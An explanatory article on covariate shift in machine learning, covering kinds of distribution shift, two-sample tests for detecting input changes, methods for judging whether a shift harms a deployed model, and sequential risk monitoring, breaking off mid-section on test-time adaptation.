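# Covariate Shift and Predicting a Model's Performance on New Data

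## What is covariate shift?

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that a predictive model receives while the relation between those inputs and the correct answers stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Covariate shift can occur when people build a model on one dataset and use it on another, such as when a hospital buys a diagnostic program developed on data from another hospital's patients.

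A model takes an input x, such as an X-ray or a patient's record, and returns a prediction of the label y, the correct answer. A loss function scores how bad each prediction is. The simplest one gives 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The model's risk is its average loss over the whole population of cases, which for this simple loss is the error rate. In symbols, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where f is the model, ℓ is the loss and E is the average over the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels. Developers can't measure the loss on the whole population, so they average it over a finite sample and call the result the empirical risk.

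All of this assumes a single distribution. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem using two. The source distribution supplies the training data, and the target distribution supplies the data the model faces afterwards. If developers test a model on part of the data they collected, those test data also come from the source. Each distribution has its own risk, and training reduces the source risk but may not reduce the target risk.

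Suppose a screening model uses patients' records to predict whether they have a certain disease. It is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. Most patients in the developers' test data are younger, but the clinic that uses the model treats mainly older people.

| | Error rate | Share of test data (source) | Share of patients in use (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 5% | 80% | 30% |
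| Older patients | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| All patients | | 8% error | 15.5% error |

The developers measured an error of 8% and the clinic gets 15.5%, nearly double. Nothing about the disease has changed. A patient with a given record is as likely to be ill as before, and the model returns the same prediction for that record. The clinic simply sees more of the people on whom the model was always weak. (The example supposes that the clinic's older patients resemble the older patients in the test data, and likewise for the younger ones. Otherwise the 5% and the 20% could move too.)

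The developers may have followed the standard procedure of setting aside a random part of their data, keeping it out of training and measuring the error on it. With 10,000 held-out patients, the 8% estimate would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way. But that margin applies only to the source risk. Testing ten times as many patients from the same source would narrow the margin, but 8% would still be the wrong figure for the clinic.

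Without some assumption about how source and target relate, there is no limit to how wrong a held-out score can be. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme case in which a classifier tells cats from dogs and the photographs stay the same, but all the labels swap, so that every "cat" now counts as a dog. A classifier that used to err on 8% of the photographs now errs on 92%, and nobody could detect this from unlabeled photographs. Every method for coping with changed data therefore starts by assuming that something has stayed fixed.

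### Three kinds of shift

The usual assumptions come from splitting the joint distribution p(x, y) into two factors, which can be done in two ways. The first is p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is how common each input is and p(y|x) is the chance of each answer given that input. The second is p(y)p(x|y), where p(y) is how common each answer is and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs with that answer.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input, p(y|x), does not. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Suppose a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes the distribution of those habits. The risk for any given habit stays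 the same because, if we ignore passive smoking as Storkey does, a person's risk doesn't depend on how much other people smoke.

Under **label shift**, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. An outbreak would explain the increase, because more people would have pneumonia but the disease would look the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.

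Under **concept shift**, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. The textbook's examples include the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which committees revise. A patient with the same symptoms can meet the criteria for a diagnosis one year but not the next.

These categories overlap, because a label shift normally changes p(y|x) as well. Suppose that 80% of people with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of everyone else, and that 0.1% of patients have pneumonia in summer and 5% in January. A patient with a cough then has about a 0.8% chance of having pneumonia in summer and about a 30% chance in January. A model that learned the summer relation between cough and pneumonia would be badly wrong in January, and a correction that assumed covariate shift would not fix the error. The case is still called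 label shift because p(x|y) stays the same, and a statistician can use that fact to correct the model. In an unrestricted concept shift, no such distribution has to stay the same, and after a drastic one, according to the textbook, there is little better to do than collect new labels and train again.

The choice between assuming covariate shift and label shift depends largely on the direction of causation. Covariate shift is the natural guess when the inputs cause the label, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift is the natural guess when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Real problems mix the two directions. In the screening example, the older clientele fits covariate shift well enough because age is not a symptom, but an epidemic at the same clinic would not. The two shifts can also have similar effects on the model's predictions. If older people have the disease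 more often, the model will flag more patients as the clientele ages, much as it would during an outbreak, so the number of positive predictions doesn't show which shift has happened.

### Overlap and specification

How much anyone can do about a covariate shift depends on two further conditions. The first is overlap, which means that every input that is possible in the target can also occur in the source. The screening example has overlap because 20% of the test patients are over 60. If the developers had tested nobody that old, their data would contain no information about the model's error on such patients. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example of covariate shift in which a vision model learns from daytime images and then works at night. If no training image was nearly as dark as the night images, overlap is missing as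 well.

Where source and target inputs don't overlap, the usual measure of concept shift is undefined, and no amount of data can estimate it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a conditional probability such as p(y|x) is fixed only where inputs actually occur. At inputs the source never produces, its p(y|x) can take any value without contradicting anything, so checking whether p(y|x) "stayed the same" there means comparing the target with an arbitrary number. Chen and Xia instead pair each target input with nearby source inputs and compare the labels across the pairs. This gives a definite answer to a somewhat different question, and the answer depends on which inputs count as close.

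The second condition concerns the model family, the set of relations between x and y that a training method can choose from. A family is well specified if it contains the true relation and misspecified if it does not. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the family consists of straight lines. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error has a slope of 1. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line has a slope of 3, so a covariate shift from the first range to the second changes which line is best. If the family also contains parabolas, the same curve is best on both ranges, and the remaining error comes from learning from a limited sample.

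In practice, most model families are misspecified to some degree. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) notes that nature is often more complicated than the model family allows. It suggests very flexible families as a partial remedy, and the bootstrap, a resampling technique, to estimate the remaining error.

The covariate shift assumption is also of little use without a further assumption about the family of labelling rules. Shai Ben-David, in the closing discussion of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls it practically vacuous on its own. With rich inputs such as images, the same x hardly ever appears in both the source and target samples. Every training label could therefore be 1 and every target label 0, and one fixed labelling rule would still fit them all, so p(y|x) need not have changed. The assumption starts to constrain the target labels once someone also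 restricts the rule, for instance by assuming that a linear function comes close to it. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption untestable, because checking it requires the missing target labels. They consider this a particular problem for safety, since a model that relies on a false assumption can fail silently.

### Where the term comes from

The problem is much older than the term "covariate shift". Some people are more likely than others to be included in a survey. Storkey gives the example of street surveys, which tend to miss people with poor mobility. Survey statisticians correct for this by weighting each respondent in inverse proportion to their chance of being included.

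Econometricians worked on a harder version, in which the chance of entering the sample depends on the outcome being studied. Storkey credits James Heckman with the first solution, in 1974. It models the outcome and the selection together and allows their random parts to correlate. If the random parts are independent, selection depends only on the inputs, and the problem is ordinary covariate shift.

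A chapter of Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of mainly older men. It had blood from sick patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences that had nothing to do with the disease. The chapter calls this extreme covariate shift and says conventional methods were unlikely to correct it. By the strict definition, the problem was probably worse than covariate shift, because p(y|x) differed along with p(x). The startup had chosen its samples by health, so nearly all the older men in its data were sick, which is not true of older men in general.

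The term dates from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper covers sample surveys and designed experiments in which the observed covariates are distributed differently from the population's. It shows that, for large samples, the best fit under a misspecified family of models weights each observation by the ratio of the two densities at that point, while the unweighted fit is best under a well-specified family. Shimodaira later recalled that when someone at a workshop asked why people call it covariate shift, the answer from the audience was that Shimodaira had needed a title for the paper. Shimodaira also played down the weighting, which was already known from surveys, and had moved on to another subject, partly for lack of a good application.

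### The usual situation, and two aims

The applications have since come from machine learning. Amodei and colleagues describe a situation in which developers have a lot of labelled source data but few or no target labels. Unlabelled target inputs are often plentiful. For example, the clinic has the records of everyone it screens long before it learns who was ill. Storkey doubts that developers should ever have no target labels at all, and writes that "only the most foolhardy practitioner" would rely on a correction without ever checking it in the new setting. But the first labels may come late, and people have to decide before then whether to trust the model.

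Amodei and colleagues set two aims for this situation. The model should often perform well on the target distribution, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or get help from a person. Reweighting the source data serves the first aim. The second is in one way more modest, since it makes sense even when the model can't predict well. If the new data look nothing like the old, it would be enough to estimate that the error is now very high. Ordinary systems also miss this second aim. Some of the group had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones while still assigning high confidence to their wrong answers.

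Judging a model's confidence takes two separate measures, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match observed frequencies, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A screening model that gave every patient 92% confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5. It would be perfectly calibrated on the developers' test data but overconfident by 7.5 percentage points at the clinic. A model that gave 95% for younger patients and 80% for older ones would be calibrated in both places.

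## How can you tell that the inputs have changed?

A covariate shift changes the inputs, so the clinic can check for one in its first week, without labels, by comparing its own patients' records with the developers' test data. This comparison can't show whether p(y|x) stayed the same, so a detected change may be a covariate shift, a label shift or a mixture. It also doesn't show whether the change does any harm.

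Two samples always differ a little, even when they come from the same distribution. A two-sample test checks whether the difference is bigger than chance would normally produce.

### How a two-sample test works

The test starts from the null hypothesis that source and target inputs have the same distribution. The tester then picks a test statistic, a number that tends to grow as the samples become less alike. Suppose the statistic is the difference in mean age. Four patients in the developers' data were 31, 38, 45 and 52 years old, and the clinic's first four are 58, 63, 67 and 74. The means are 41.5 and 65.5, so the statistic is 24 years.

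A permutation test checks whether 24 years is a large difference by pooling the eight ages and splitting them again into two groups of four. If the null hypothesis is true, the "source" label is arbitrary, and the real split is one of 70 equally likely ones. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference of 24 years or more. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, here 2/70 or about 0.03. Larger samples have too many splits to list, so software shuffles the data at random a few hundred times instead.

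A test that signals a change whenever the p-value is below 0.05, the significance level (α), will give a false alarm in about 5% of the cases where nothing has changed. A clinic that ran this test on fresh data every day would get a false alarm about once every three weeks, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold or some other correction.

A test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the distributions differ. It depends on the sample sizes and on how the distributions differ. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe the usual way to measure it, which is to repeatedly draw a sample from each of two distributions that differ, run the test, and count the alarms. A good test will detect even a trivial difference given enough data, but when there is little data, the absence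 of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing changed.

### Four tests

The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test** compares one numerical feature at a time. Let F(z) be the share of a sample that lies at or below the value z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

D = max over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|

In the screening example, the younger group includes 80% of the source patients but only 30% of the clinic's patients, so D for age is at least 0.5.

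An input with K features needs K of these tests, and each can give a false alarm. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so testing every pixel at the 5% level would give about 39 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction raises the alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which is about 0.00006 for this image. This keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5% or less, however the features depend on each other, but makes real changes harder to detect. Testing features one at a time also misses some changes entirely. If age and blood pressure each keep their old distribution, but older patients no longer tend to have higher blood pressure, none of the K tests can detect the change.

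**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares whole inputs. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls, and by default people use the median distance between points. If s and s′ are two source inputs and t and t′ are two target inputs, then

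MMD² = average κ(s, s′) + average κ(t, t′) − 2 × average κ(s, t)

When both samples come from the same distribution, a source input is on average as similar to a target input as to another source input, so the terms cancel except for sampling noise. When the target distribution has shifted away from the source, the average similarity between source and target inputs drops and MMD² rises. With a kernel like this one, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the test can in principle detect any change given enough data. A permutation test gives the p-value. The main drawback is that the computation runs over every pair of inputs, so doubling the sample sizes quadruples the computation.

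A **domain classifier** turns detection into a prediction problem. The tester splits both samples in half, trains a classifier on the first halves to tell source inputs from target inputs, and measures its accuracy on the second halves. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. With 100 held-out inputs, equally many from each side, 61 correct answers would be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000, an accuracy of 51% would be enough. The classifier also shows people what changed, because they can look at the inputs it assigns to the target most confidently. (Its outputs can serve as importance weights too, which is a matter for the section on reweighting.)

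**Black-box shift detection** uses the deployed model itself. The tester runs the model on both samples and compares the outputs instead of the inputs. The idea comes from the same work by Lipton and colleagues as the pneumonia example, and under label shift it has a guarantee. Write ŷ for the predicted label and q for target probabilities. Under label shift, the inputs with a given true label look the same as before, so the model makes the same mistakes on them and p(ŷ|y) stays fixed. The share of each prediction in the target is therefore

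q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y), summed over the labels y

Suppose a pneumonia detector flags 80% of patients who have the disease and 2% of those who don't. It will flag 2.1% of patients when 0.1% have pneumonia, and 5.9% when 5% do. If the matrix of p(ŷ|y) is invertible and the source contains every label, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of labels does. A detector that flagged 2% of both sick and healthy patients would flag 2% of patients however many were sick, because its matrix is not invertible. Lipton and colleagues tested for changes in the distribution of predictions on handwritten digits with altered label proportions. This test beat kernel tests on the raw images and came close to a test that used the true labels.

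Nothing similar holds for covariate shift. The inputs can change without changing the predictions, so how well the method works there has to be tested by experiment.

### What *Failing Loudly* found

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared all four approaches on two standard image collections: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They left the source data unchanged and altered the target data. They added random noise to some images and rotated, shifted and zoomed others, or perturbed them with an adversarial attack, a small change designed to make a classifier fail. In one condition they removed some or all of the images of one class, which is a label shift. The alterations varied in strength and affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. Each test used between 10 and 10,000 target images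 and a significance level of 5%. The table gives the share of shifts each test detected.

| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| MMD on 32 features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
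| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |

The softmax outputs are the probabilities the model assigns to the ten classes, so this test needs only ten KS comparisons. It did best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts and the guarantee didn't apply. A chi-squared test on the counts of predicted labels did much worse, presumably because the probability of the top class often falls before the predicted label changes.

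The domain classifier was weak with 100 images or fewer. It has only half of an already small sample from which to learn what distinguishes the target data, whereas the deployed model had already learned from tens of thousands of images. The classifier caught up somewhat as the samples grew. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing one feature at a time did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction.

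Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. With 100 images, the softmax test detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. It detected faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. Removing images of one class was also hard to detect, with a rate of 7% at 100 images and 70% at 10,000. The theorem covers exactly this case, but it concerns whole distributions and doesn't guarantee that a small sample will be enough. The 47% average is specific to this mixture of simulated shifts, so a hospital or a bank shouldn't expect the same figure from its own data.

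As a check, Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tests on the unaltered MNIST data. The standard split into training and test images is supposed to be random, but the tests detected a shift. Many of the images that the domain classifier singled out were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is barely visible and seems harmless, so a tiny p-value is little evidence that a shift matters.

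### Why more dimensions make it harder

MMD on raw pixels was among the weaker tests in the table, and there is a theoretical reason for this. Suppose the source and target points have independent noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, and differ only by a shift of one unit along one coordinate. The squared distance between a random source point and a random target point then averages 2 per coordinate, plus 1 for the shift. In one dimension, the shift raises the average from 2 to 3, with a standard deviation of about 3. In 1,000 dimensions, it raises the average from 2,000 to 2,001, with a standard deviation of about 89. The shift is the same size, but any test based on distances between points has to detect it against much more noise.

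For a while many people believed that kernel tests escaped this problem. Reddi and colleagues trace the belief to two sources. One was a theorem that the error in estimating MMD doesn't grow with the dimension. The theorem is true, but in examples like this one MMD itself shrinks towards zero, so it still gets harder to distinguish from zero. The other source was the choice of experiments. Some simulations moved the target by one unit along every coordinate, so each added dimension brought new evidence of a shift and power hardly fell. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should hold the total difference between the distributions fixed as dimensions are added. They measure that difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. When they held it fixed, power fell with dimension for every bandwidth they tried.

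A test's power can fall steeply as the number of dimensions grows. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, Santoro and Panaretos (2025) simulated pairs of samples, with 100 points in each, whose means differed in only two coordinates. A modern MMD test that tries several bandwidths detected the difference every time in 50 dimensions, but only 35% of the time in 1,500.

The usual remedy is to reduce the inputs to fewer numbers first, as black-box shift detection does when it replaces an image with ten probabilities. But any reduction maps many different inputs to the same output, and if the target contains more of one of these inputs and equally less of another, the distribution of the reduced data doesn't change. Suppose the screening model gives a 30% risk both to a group of smokers aged 40 and to a group of non-smokers aged 70. If the clinic gets fewer of the smokers and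 equally many more of the non-smokers, the model's outputs have the same distribution as before, and a test on them can't detect the change however much data it gets. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct. They guess that the cases are rare unless somebody is trying to evade the test, which seems plausible for shifts that occur naturally.

### Newer tests and pretrained models

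Testers now commonly use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained neural network computes for an input on the way to its output. An embedding usually has hundreds of dimensions, so it keeps more information than ten class probabilities do but is still far more compact than the pixels. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026), a typical case, summarises the size of a shift by comparing the means and covariances of 768-dimensional embeddings, which come from the vision model DINOv2 for images and from the language model GPT-2 for scientific papers. To compare the means, it divides the distance between them by the overall spread of the source embeddings.

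Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried off-the-shelf detection software on aerial photographs. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further to recognise scenes in one aerial dataset. When they switched to two other aerial datasets, the smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of them. KS, MMD and related tests compared the embeddings in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Larger windows generally improved detection, though some tests were already reliable at 16 images and others were poor. The published rates cover only shifted windows, so they don't show how often each test would give a false alarm. Methods that score each image separately gave an answer immediately but ranked new images above old ones only moderately well, with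 an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77.

Tests still lose power on embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, and newer tests try to use more of the information in the same data. MMD uses a kernel to map the two samples into a space of many features, then compares only their averages. The test by Santoro and Panaretos also compares their covariances in that space. It treats each mapped sample as a Gaussian distribution and computes a regularised likelihood ratio between the two. In theory, as the regularisation goes to zero, this quantity tends to zero if the distributions are equal and to infinity if they differ at all.

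The gain depends on the kind of shift. When five coordinates out of 1,500 had three times the usual variance, the two versions of the new test detected the change 83% and 94% of the time, compared with 23% for the best competing test. For the shift in means described earlier, the better version detected the change 34% of the time, no better than MMD. The new test's computing time also grows with the cube of the sample size, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. These simulations used simple artificial distributions, and a user can't know beforehand whether a real shift will affect the means or the variances.

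Comparing only means and covariances has a limit of its own. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, studies tests built from moments, which are averages of products of the coordinates. A mean is a moment of order 1 and a covariance one of order 2. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1 on each axis, and the change consists of a small feature of size ε that contains a fraction f of the data. Kaleche proves that a test built from moments needs an order of at least

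N = log(1/f) / (2ε)

to be sure of detecting it. For a cluster of size 0.05 that holds 1% of the data, N is about 46, so means and covariances come nowhere near. The formula gives a minimum only, and reaching it may not be enough. As a counterexample, Kaleche constructs a ring whose mean, covariance and fourth-order moments all equal those of a filled disk, although the ring has a hole in the middle.

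The limit doesn't apply to MMD, because its kernel isn't a polynomial, but MMD needs a suitable bandwidth. Kaleche planted small clusters of known radius in sets of text embeddings and found that the bandwidth that detected them best had a median of 1.12 times the cluster's radius over 26 runs. In another experiment, which distorted the embeddings without changing their mean or covariance, MMD had an AUROC of only 0.60 with the default bandwidth and 1.00 with a quarter of that bandwidth or less. But Reddi and colleagues found that the default was the best choice for one simple shift between Gaussian distributions and too small for another kind of distribution. Since nobody knows the scale of a shift in advance, it is sensible to try several bandwidths and correct for the number of tests.

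### Small shifts

Small covariate shifts are still hard to detect in single inputs. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) scored images one at a time with 14 methods that had never been trained on shifted examples. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.59 on ImageNet-V2, little better than guessing. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the same procedure as the original ImageNet. Four of the methods reached 0.84 or more on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renditions of the same objects.

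A shift is easier to detect in a batch of images than in a single image, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.55, and a tester compares the scores of old and new images with a standard rank test. With 100 images in each group, 0.55 is only about 1.2 standard errors above chance. With 1,000 in each, it is almost 4, which is strong evidence of a change. The tester can therefore be confident that the collection has shifted without being able to identify a single image that doesn't belong. For example, a test on learned embeddings in *AutoSciDACT* (2025) found a clear shift between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later set whose makers matched it to the original as closely as they could.

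Training on examples of the shift helps to detect it in single images. In the comparison by Gabetni and colleagues, a supervised detector scored 0.91 on ImageNet-V2 but only 0.72 on ImageNet-R, below the best unsupervised methods. Their own method needs only known source images and an unlabelled pool that mixes source and shifted images. It starts with the pool images farthest from the source in an embedding space, adds their neighbours step by step, and then trains a classifier on the two groups. Its average AUROC on the small ImageNet shifts was 0.98. This takes less supervision than labelled examples of the shift, but the pool must still contain shifted images, much as a domain classifier needs unlabelled target inputs.

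The choice of embedding matters here too. Gabetni and colleagues found that the middle layers of a vision network separated shifted images from ordinary ones better than the last layers, which are specialised for telling classes apart and tend to drop other information about the input. This is a milder form of the hidden-shift problem.

Detectors trained on one kind of shift also vary in how well they detect others. When Gabetni and colleagues trained their method on images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, its AUROC on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.63. When they trained it on computer-generated images instead, its AUROC on the same photographs was 0.90. If you don't know what kind of shift to expect, you can't be sure of choosing the right training data.

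## How can you tell whether a change does harm?

With enough data, a two-sample test can detect almost any change in the inputs, including changes that hardly affect the model's error. In the screening example, the model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. Suppose the share of older patients rises from 20% to 25%. The overall error rises from 8% to 8.75%, which few clinics would worry about. But with 10,000 patients in each sample, the change in the share is more than eight standard errors, so a test would easily detect it. A test would detect a fall to 15% just as easily, even though the error would drop to 7.25%.

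Rabanser and colleagues found a clear case of a harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from every side. They used views from 0° to 175° as the source and views from 180° to 355° as the target. Their tests easily detected the shift between the two sets, and correctly detected none when they split the views at random. But the shift did not lower the classifier's accuracy on the new views.

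A shift is harmful if it raises the model's risk by more than a tolerance ε that the user has chosen:

R_target(f) > R_source(f) + ε

With a tolerance of two percentage points, the clinic's shift becomes harmful once more than a third of its patients are older. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is a covariate shift or a label shift. Real changes often fit neither category. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, which changes p(y), and may also mutate, which changes p(x|y).

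Calculating the target risk requires labels. One option is to collect a few where they are most informative. Rabanser and colleagues took the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigned to the target and checked the deployed model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. If only a few inputs have changed, though, the check covers only those and exaggerates the effect on the model's average accuracy.

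### Detection by disagreement

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test that needs no target labels. It trains new models to match the deployed model on source data but disagree with it on the target inputs. If the new models can easily do both, the source data don't settle what to predict for those inputs, because models that fit the source equally well give different predictions. There is then less reason to trust the deployed model's predictions on them.

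Each new model g is trained to minimise, up to a constant factor,

Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over source examples + λ Σ ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) over target inputs

Here f is the deployed model and ℓ is the usual training loss. The disagreement loss ℓ̃ is smallest when g spreads its probability evenly over all the labels that f did not choose. With m target inputs, λ is 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more source example right. The tester also checks, on fresh source data, that g is still about as accurate as f.

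One model may not disagree with f on every target input, so the next is trained to disagree on the inputs that remain. The disagreement rate is the share of target inputs on which at least one new model differs from f. Flexible models can disagree a little even without a shift, so the tester repeats the procedure with unseen source inputs and compares the two rates. Disagreement on eight of ten target inputs, but only two of ten source inputs, would suggest a harmful shift.

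Ginsberg and colleagues found that Detectron outperformed earlier tests on images and tabular data, particularly with as few as ten target inputs. They proved that a version of the test is valid if it measures disagreement on target inputs that the new models have not trained on. But ten inputs are too few to split, so in practice Detectron trains the new models and measures their disagreement on the same inputs, and relies on the comparison with the source.

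The test requires the original training data and a lot of extra training. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) explores an alternative in which a generative model produces a classifier's weights directly. This approach detected harmful covariate shifts better than the closest comparable method.

A more basic limitation is that the new models can disagree with the deployed model where it is right, because the source data may not settle the correct label. Detectron also assumes that p(y|x) is unchanged, so it can't rule out a concept shift. It could even miss the clinic's shift, in which the error nearly doubles because older patients are harder to diagnose. The developers' data include plenty of these patients, which limits how much the new models can disagree about them.

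### Monitoring the error as labels arrive

Once the clinic learns who was ill, it can measure the error directly. If it recomputes the error after every new label, and raises an alarm when an ordinary 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the acceptable level, the chance of a false alarm grows with each check. This is because the interval's 5% chance of being wrong applies to a single check, at a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who tests a fair coin for bias after every 100 tosses has a 5% chance of a false alarm at the first check, about 14% within five checks and 25% within twenty. If they keep checking forever, they are certain to get a false alarm eventually. A Bonferroni correction would prevent this, but it is too cautious because it doesn't account for each check reusing most of the same data.

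Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a loss with a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, a tolerance ε, and the largest acceptable probability δ of ever raising a false alarm.
2. From held-out source data, compute an upper bound U on the source risk that has at most a δ/2 chance of being too low.
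3. After each new labelled target case, update the average loss and a lower bound L on the target risk. The chance that L is ever too high, at any point, is at most δ/2.
4. Raise the alarm when L > U + ε.

Suppose the clinic sets δ to 5%. The developers measured an error of 8% on 10,000 patients. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives

U = 0.08 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 9.4%

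With a tolerance of two points, the alarm level is 11.4%. The clinic's true error is 15.5%, so the lower bound has to come within about 4 points of the true error to raise the alarm. An ordinary bound would need about 300 labelled patients to get that close, and a confidence sequence needs more because it has to hold at every moment. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that are tighter than Hoeffding's when the losses vary little, which raises the alarm sooner.

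The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, even if the target keeps drifting, as long as the cases are independent. Under drift, the monitor tracks the running risk, the average of the true risks so far, so it reacts slowly to a late change. If the clinic's first 1,000 patients resemble the source and the patient population then changes, the running risk doesn't pass 11.4% until about 800 more patients have come in, even if the clinic knows the running risk exactly.

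One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise the alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and instead aims for a long average time before one. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, show that the expected delay of their own change detector is shorter when the loss increases more, so it tends to detect the most harmful shifts soonest.

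### Testing by betting

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current risk instead of the running average. Their method imitates a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model's risk is above a limit r. After a case with loss z, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − r)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier cases only. Suppose the limit is 10% and λ is 1. Each mistake multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.9. If the model is wrong exactly 10% of the time, these cancel out and the wealth is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so an alarm at a wealth of 10 has at most a 10% chance of being false, however long the monitoring lasts. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the wealth typically reaches 10 after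 about 50 cases.

In practice, the bet grows when the model's recent losses are well above the limit and falls to zero when they are below it, so the gambler loses little money while the model is working well. Unlike the previous method, this one doesn't require the cases to be independent.

Timans and colleagues tested the betting method on three data streams. In the first, they gradually mixed photographs of house numbers into the CIFAR-10 images that a detector of unfamiliar inputs was supposed to accept. The second consisted of satellite images from the five years after the training period, and the third came from a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. An alarm based on the average error so far gave too many false alarms on the first stream. On the satellite images, the betting method had the shortest delays of the methods that control false alarms. But it assumes that each label arrives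 right after the prediction, so if labels take a month, the alarm comes at least a month late.

### Few labels, or none

Some models also change while in use. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its parameters using the unlabelled inputs it receives, for example to make its predictions more confident. This often helps after a shift, but sometimes the model ends up giving every input the same label.

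Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor such models without target labels. They flag a prediction if the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of its top label, is above a threshold. As shares of all cases,

error = flagged − flagged but correct + unflagged but wrong

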